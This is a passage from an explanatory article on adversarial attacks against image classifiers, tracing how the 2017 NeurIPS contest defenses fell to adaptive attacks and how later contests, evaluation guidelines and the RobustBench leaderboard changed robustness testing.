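For a targeted attack, *y* is the target label. At every step the attacker draws *k* new random patterns, averages their gradients and changes the image accordingly. The attacker doesn't have to go through all 12,528 patterns, so the attack that Xie and colleagues had thought impossible was computationally feasible. Sangxia Huang's contest entry had already averaged gradients over random distortions, but to improve transfer rather than to defeat a randomized defense.

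Athalye and colleagues attacked a randomized Inception v3 at an ε of about 8. Its accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in ten random trials out of ten. Uesato and colleagues drew random patterns in the same way and got accuracy down to about 1% at ε = 2. The results together:

| Method | Tested by | ε | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
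|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | Uesato and colleagues | 2 | 75% | 0% |
| HGD | Athalye and Carlini | 4 | not given | 0% |
| Randomization | Uesato and colleagues | 2 | 36% | about 1% |
| Randomization | Athalye and colleagues | about 8 | 32.8% | 0.0% |

For randomization, the earlier attack is the one with 21 fixed patterns. Xie and colleagues had published the 32.8% figure for one-step changes of up to 10 units, so the last row compares slightly different bounds.

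Adaptive attacks did not break every defense. Uesato and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues both tested a form of adversarial training that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had published in 2017, which trains on iterative attacks instead of one-step ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, it kept 47% accuracy at ε = 8. Uesato and colleagues did not expect its gradients to be masked, but they checked with a second attack that estimates the best direction by testing random changes to the image. This attack succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. According to Liao and colleagues, such training required too much computation for ImageNet at the time, and practical adversarial training on ImageNet used only FGSM.

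Randomization was one of nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues studied, all accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Stronger attacks have since broken almost all defenses of this general kind, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024).

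### Published methods and contest entries

These tests used the published methods, which were not necessarily the programs that had run in the contest. Uesato and colleagues deliberately tested each idea by itself, without adversarial training, whereas both contest entries contained adversarially trained networks. Athalye and colleagues also used an ordinary Inception v3. It is less clear whether Athalye and Carlini tested the contest entry. They attacked the code and trained models that TSAIL had released, which TSAIL describes as the winning submission on its download page, *Guided-Denoise*. But they describe their target as a denoiser in front of a standard classifier and do not mention the four averaged networks.

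The missing parts probably would not have saved the entries. Without the random operations, iyswim's entry was the organizers' baseline, and one of the contest's attacks had already reduced that network to 1.9%. Averaging four networks would make an attack on TSAIL's entry slower, but an attacker with the parameters can compute gradients through all four. None of the three groups tested median filtering, but Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had already defeated this type of image preprocessing when the attacker knew about it.

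### What a black-box attacker may know

The organizers concluded in their report that practical systems may be able to reach a "reasonable level of robustness" in the black-box case. They did not claim that the winning defenses could resist informed attackers, and they warned that the low worst-case scores left defenses vulnerable to anyone who found the right adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues thought much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory, but they credited the contest with real progress against attackers who do not know the defense.

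Liao and colleagues claimed robustness to white-box attacks in their abstract, and Xie and colleagues expected their combined method to withstand both white-box and black-box attacks. The 2018 results refute those claims for the methods as tested. They do not address another argument by Liao and colleagues, that defenses against black-box attacks matter more in practice because outsiders seldom have access to a deployed model's parameters.

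Athalye and Carlini replied that a "black-box" attacker may still know which defense is in use and lack only its exact parameters, and that any serious attacker would at least consider that a defense might be there. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defenses failed even against that. Many older defenses already withstood such an attacker, so doing so proved little. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wanted the attacker to know at least the architecture and the training method, and to be able to query the model. The contest's attackers had none of this, except for the public baseline inside many of the final defenses.

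The critics are more convincing about what an attacker is likely to know, especially since both teams published their methods and code soon after the contest. It is less clear what such an attacker could do, because all three groups used the defense's own parameters and did not measure how well an attack would work without them. Athalye and Carlini said only that, in their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too. Testing this for HGD would require training a second denoiser by the published method, attacking it together with its classifier, and trying the resulting images on TSAIL's original.

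## How later contests and benchmarks changed the test (2018 to 2026)

Three more contests followed in 2018. At least one of the 2017 organizers helped to launch each of them, and each changed different parts of the rules:

| Contest | What attackers could learn about a defense | Limit on changes | What counted for a defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2017 | Nothing directly | ε from 4 to 16 | Average share of altered images labeled correctly |
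| Adversarial Vision Challenge | Its labels for up to 1,000 inputs per image | None, but smaller changes scored better | Size of the smallest change that fooled it |
| Unrestricted Adversarial Examples | Everything | None, if people agreed on what the image showed | No confident mistake for 90 days |
| CAAD 2018 | Nothing directly | ε of 32 | Share of images labeled correctly after every attack |

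### Attackers who can query the defense

Kurakin organized the Adversarial Vision Challenge at NeurIPS 2018 with researchers from the University of Tübingen and elsewhere. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, their chapter on the results, argues that the 2017 defenses had an easy task because attacks that cannot query a model have to be generic, and generic attacks are much easier to resist than attacks made for one model. The organizers therefore let each attack send a defense up to 1,000 inputs per image and receive the resulting labels, but not probabilities or gradients. To limit the computing entrants needed, they used images of only 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.

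There was no ε. An attack had to find the smallest change that worked, measured by L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values. Write *x*<sub>a,d</sub> for the adversarial example that attack *a* finds for image *x* and defense *d*, and *A*<sub>5</sub> for the five best attacks. The score of a defense was

$$\operatorname{median}_{x}\; \min_{a \in A_5} \left\| x_{a,d} - x \right\|_2$$

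Taking the minimum counts only the most damaging of the five attacks on each image, so weak attacks could not raise a defense's score as they had in 2017. Using only five attacks also saved computing time. By the organizers' estimate, running 100 attacks against 100 defenses on 200 images would have taken up to 925 days on one graphics processor, and elimination rounds cut this to 82 days.

A defense also had to give the same label every time it received the same image. This rule would have excluded iyswim's random resizing in the form that came second in 2017.

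The defense track drew 352 participants, the non-targeted track 96 and the targeted track 63. Team Petuum-CMU won the defense track with a new form of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image *x* with label *y*. The second penalizes the model *f* if some altered image *x′* within the bound gets a different prediction from the original, and λ controls the weight of this penalty. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), attacks needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool this entry than to fool the runner-up. In tests on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 8, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a white-box attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced accuracy on unaltered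 images from 91.3% to 81.7%.

The next two defenses also used adversarial training with iterative attacks. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the second-placed targeted attack, notes that none of the winning defenses used a denoiser, although one had won the year before. The team still allowed for denoisers in its attack. It reasoned that denoisers and random transformations filter out fine detail, so it searched mainly among smooth patterns.

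The winning non-targeted attack, by team JeromeR, still relied on transfer even though it could query the defense. It computed promising directions on 11 models of its own, then used its queries to find how far it had to move the image in each direction before the defense changed its label. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018) lists a best score of 1.600. If the color values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual for this measure, this equals changing every value by about 3.7 on the scale of 0 to 255.

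After the contest, the organizers attacked the three best defenses with full access to their gradients. The defenses' advantage over the baselines carried over to this white-box test only "to a small extent". The winning attacks, with 1,000 queries per image, came much closer than the baseline attacks to the strength of white-box attacks.

### A contest without a limit on changes

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more radical design and explicitly contrasted it with the 2017 contest. The new contest would have no end date, and attackers would get each defense's code and parameters and could submit any image.

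Attackers' images did not have to stay close to a labeled photograph, so human judges had to decide what each one showed. The task was therefore very simple, to tell birds from bicycles, and the judges had to agree unanimously. A model could abstain when it was unsure, but it had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, and label them correctly. A single confident mistake would break the defense. The first defense to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money.

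Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks before the main contest. They expected it to attract many "uninteresting defenses" that would resist only those three. But even the warm-up was hard. On its *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project page, Google Brain lists accuracies from 98.8% down to 2.5% for one of its own models. The page still describes the warm-up as under way and says that the contest will begin once the fixed attacks "have been conclusively solved", so the main contest apparently never started.

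### The 2017 format with stricter scoring

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) stayed closest to the original. According to GeekPwn (2018), the Shanghai hacking contest that hosted it, Kurakin and Goodfellow launched it with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. Prizes totaled $100,000. Attackers still could not query the defenses, but everyone could study and reuse the programs that the 2017 teams had published. The organizers fixed ε at 32, twice the earlier maximum, and cut the time per image from five seconds to one, on a faster processor.

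They also changed how they scored defenses. An image now counted as correctly labeled only if the defense got it right after every one of the attacks. Xie, Wu and colleagues, in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, call this criterion "all-or-nothing". Write *c*(*a*, *d*, *x*) = 1 if defense *d* labels image *x* correctly after attack *a*, and 0 if it does not. With *X* as the set of images, the score is

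$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\, \min_{a \in A}\, c(a,d,x)$$

The all-or-nothing score is stricter than even the 2017 worst-case score, which used the single most damaging attack across all images. Suppose each of 48 attacks fools a defense on a different 2% of the images. The defense's average and worst-case scores are both 98%, but its all-or-nothing score is 4%.

Xie and colleagues applied the new criterion to TSAIL's winning defense from 2017, using the five best attacks of that year at ε = 32. The defense's accuracy was 0.04%. TSAIL had trained for a bound half that size, so the scoring doesn't explain all of the drop from 95.3%. Without two of the attacks, iwiwi's attack network and toshi-k's smoothed attack, accuracy was 13.4%. This supports Akiba's suggestion that the leading defenses were weak against attacks unlike the rest.

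Cihang Xie, a member of the 2017 runner-up team, won the CAAD defense track with colleagues from Facebook and Johns Hopkins University. Their entry labeled 50.6% of the images correctly after all 48 attacks. TSAIL came second with 40.8%, and the next three scored 8.6%, 3.6% and 0.6%.

The winners moved the denoising inside the network. They had noticed that a small change to an image causes strong activity in irrelevant parts of the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that its layers compute from the image. Their denoising blocks replace the features at each position with a weighted average of the features at all positions, giving similar features more weight. Because averaging also removes useful detail, another layer then mixes the result back into the original features. The winners trained the blocks and the rest of the network together through adversarial training, whereas TSAIL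 had trained its denoiser in front of a fixed classifier.

Most of the gain came from adversarial training. A network with this training but no denoising blocks kept 43.1% accuracy against the five 2017 attacks. Adding four blocks raised accuracy to 46.4%, and adding blocks throughout the network raised it to 49.5%. The team trained on 30-step attacks at ε = 16, which took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors for its larger baseline network. A year earlier, Liao and colleagues had thought such training would require too much computation for ImageNet.

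Xie's network with four blocks also withstood white-box attacks far better than the 2017 winner, keeping 42.6% accuracy at ε = 16 after 2,000 steps of PGD. These attacks aimed at random wrong labels, so an attack that accepted any wrong label might have done more damage. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 65.3%, compared with 79.1% for the same network with ordinary training.

### The 2017 images and the momentum attack

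Both attack tracks of CAAD went to the same team, whose report is also an early example of how researchers reused the 2017 material. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, first submitted TSAIL's momentum attack, MI-FGSM, with seven steps instead of ten to meet the time limit. It placed seventh in a development round. For the non-targeted track they then turned to an attack network of the kind that iwiwi had built, trained for changes of up to 16, and simply doubled the changes it produced. They compared the methods on the 1,000 development images from 2017:

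| Defense | Fooled by FGSM | Fooled by MI-FGSM, seven steps | Fooled by the attack network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL's denoiser (1st in 2017) | 18.6% | 69.9% | 100% |
| Random resizing (2nd in 2017) | 14.6% | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| NASNet, with no defense | 33.9% | 92.9% | 100% |

The team acknowledges that the comparison favors the attack network in one respect, because the time limit did not apply to its training. Both attacks had also used some of the networks inside the two defenses as source models, but neither had used NASNet.

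The attack network fooled one of the team's own defenses on 98.0% of the images. This defense kept only the two most significant bits of each color value, leaving four possible levels. The team expected this to remove any change of up to 32, but the levels are 64 apart, so a change of 32 can push three-quarters of all color values into a different level.

Momentum's advantage in transfer disappears when the attacker knows the model. In the TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, the most robust model kept 56.61% accuracy under PGD, slightly less than the 57.95% it kept under MI-FGSM. Xie and colleagues also found PGD stronger than the other white-box attacks they tried on ImageNet, including the momentum version. This fits TSAIL's view that momentum reduces overfitting to the source model, since such overfitting does no harm when the source model is also the target.

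### Guidelines for testing a defense

In 2019 Carlini, Athalye and others who had broken the winning entries joined Goodfellow, Kurakin and other contest organizers to write *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses. They start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They argue that without one, nobody can show that a claim of robustness is false.

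The guidelines base their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. A system may keep a small, replaceable secret such as a key, but its designers should assume that the attacker knows how it works. Fresh random numbers can count as such a secret if the attacker knows their distribution. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying attackers who are unaware of the defense. Two of the three 2017 organizers thus helped write a standard that their own contest had not met, although the guidelines allow other tests when the aim is to stop an attacker without access to the model.

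The guidelines also include checks on the attacks, because an attack may fail if it is used incorrectly. An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack, and a white-box attack should beat one transferred from another model. As ε grows, the success rate should eventually reach 100%. If any of these checks fails, the test probably overstates the defense's robustness. The adversarially trained Inception v3 that Tramèr and colleagues tested in 2017 would have failed the second check. Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting success image by image across all the attacks, which is the CAAD criterion.

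They warned against treating the checklist as sufficient, and a later study supported the warning. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defenses from leading conferences. By then nearly all new defenses were tested against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. Yet all 13 had much lower accuracy under better attacks than originally reported, and most were no more robust than a baseline model.

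The new attacks used no new techniques and were generally simpler than the ones they replaced. Some of the defenses' creators had reused an attack that broke a different defense, without considering how their own differed. Others had maximized a loss that didn't reliably predict whether the classifier would make a mistake, so even an attack that found the highest possible loss might have failed. No single strategy would have worked against all 13 defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

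### A fixed set of attacks

*RobustBench* (2020) nevertheless automated most of the work. It is a public leaderboard that began with more than 120 evaluations, all using a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. One of the attacks uses only the model's outputs, and an image counts as correctly labeled only if all four fail to fool the model.

This works because RobustBench excludes models that use randomness when classifying or run an optimization for each image. It excludes them because these features can defeat standard attacks without making a model robust. iyswim's 2017 entry would again have been ineligible.

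A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack makes results comparable over time, because anyone can run it on a new model. Adding a new defense to the 2017 ranking would require the same collection of attacks used then. Using several different attacks also makes a test less likely to overstate a model's robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports tests of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 4. Under PGD with 100 steps, one wide ResNet kept 48.4% accuracy and a small transformer kept 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet fell to 42.4% and the transformer to 43.1%. The transformer's lead under AutoAttack was only seven images, but PGD alone had overstated the ResNet's accuracy by six percentage points.

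A fixed set of attacks lacks an opponent who studies the particular defense. Developers can also tune their models to AutoAttack, knowingly or not, so RobustBench accepts results from outside researchers whose attacks lower a model's accuracy further, and lists them beside its own. In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, one model's accuracy is 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under another attack. The gap is small compared with the accuracy that the 2017 winners lost under adaptive attacks, probably because RobustBench's entry rules exclude the defenses that are hardest to evaluate accurately with standard attacks.

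The 2017 contest did not provide such an opponent either, because its attackers could not see the defenses they were attacking. They were inventive, though, and produced attacks that a fixed set would not have contained, such as iwiwi's jigsaw patterns. Among the later contests, only the bird-or-bicycle design would have let rival teams attack with full knowledge of the defenses.

*VanillaBench* (2026) reported in July 2026 that one of the best ImageNet results on RobustBench was 62.12% robust accuracy at ε = 4. The model is a Swin-L, a large transformer, with a method called MeanSparse that suppresses small variations in the network's features. It labels 78.80% of unaltered images correctly. In the same study, the robust accuracy of ImageNet entries ranges from 26% to 64%. Robust models are generally 8.5 to 20 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the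 same design.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) links recent gains to larger models and more training data. On ImageNet, model size has probably mattered more, since 29 of the 30 entries that *VanillaBench* examined used no additional data.

The gap between 62.12% and TSAIL's 95.3% does not show that defenses have become worse, because the two figures come from different tests. TSAIL's figure is an average over many weak attacks without access to the defense, on images chosen to be easy. The newer figure counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, three of which use the model's own gradients. The 2017 test was harder in one respect, since its attacks could use an ε of up to 16, compared with 4 in the newer test. Athalye and Carlini's white-box test of TSAIL's method is a closer comparison. It also used an ε of 4, and it reduced the method's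 accuracy to 0%.
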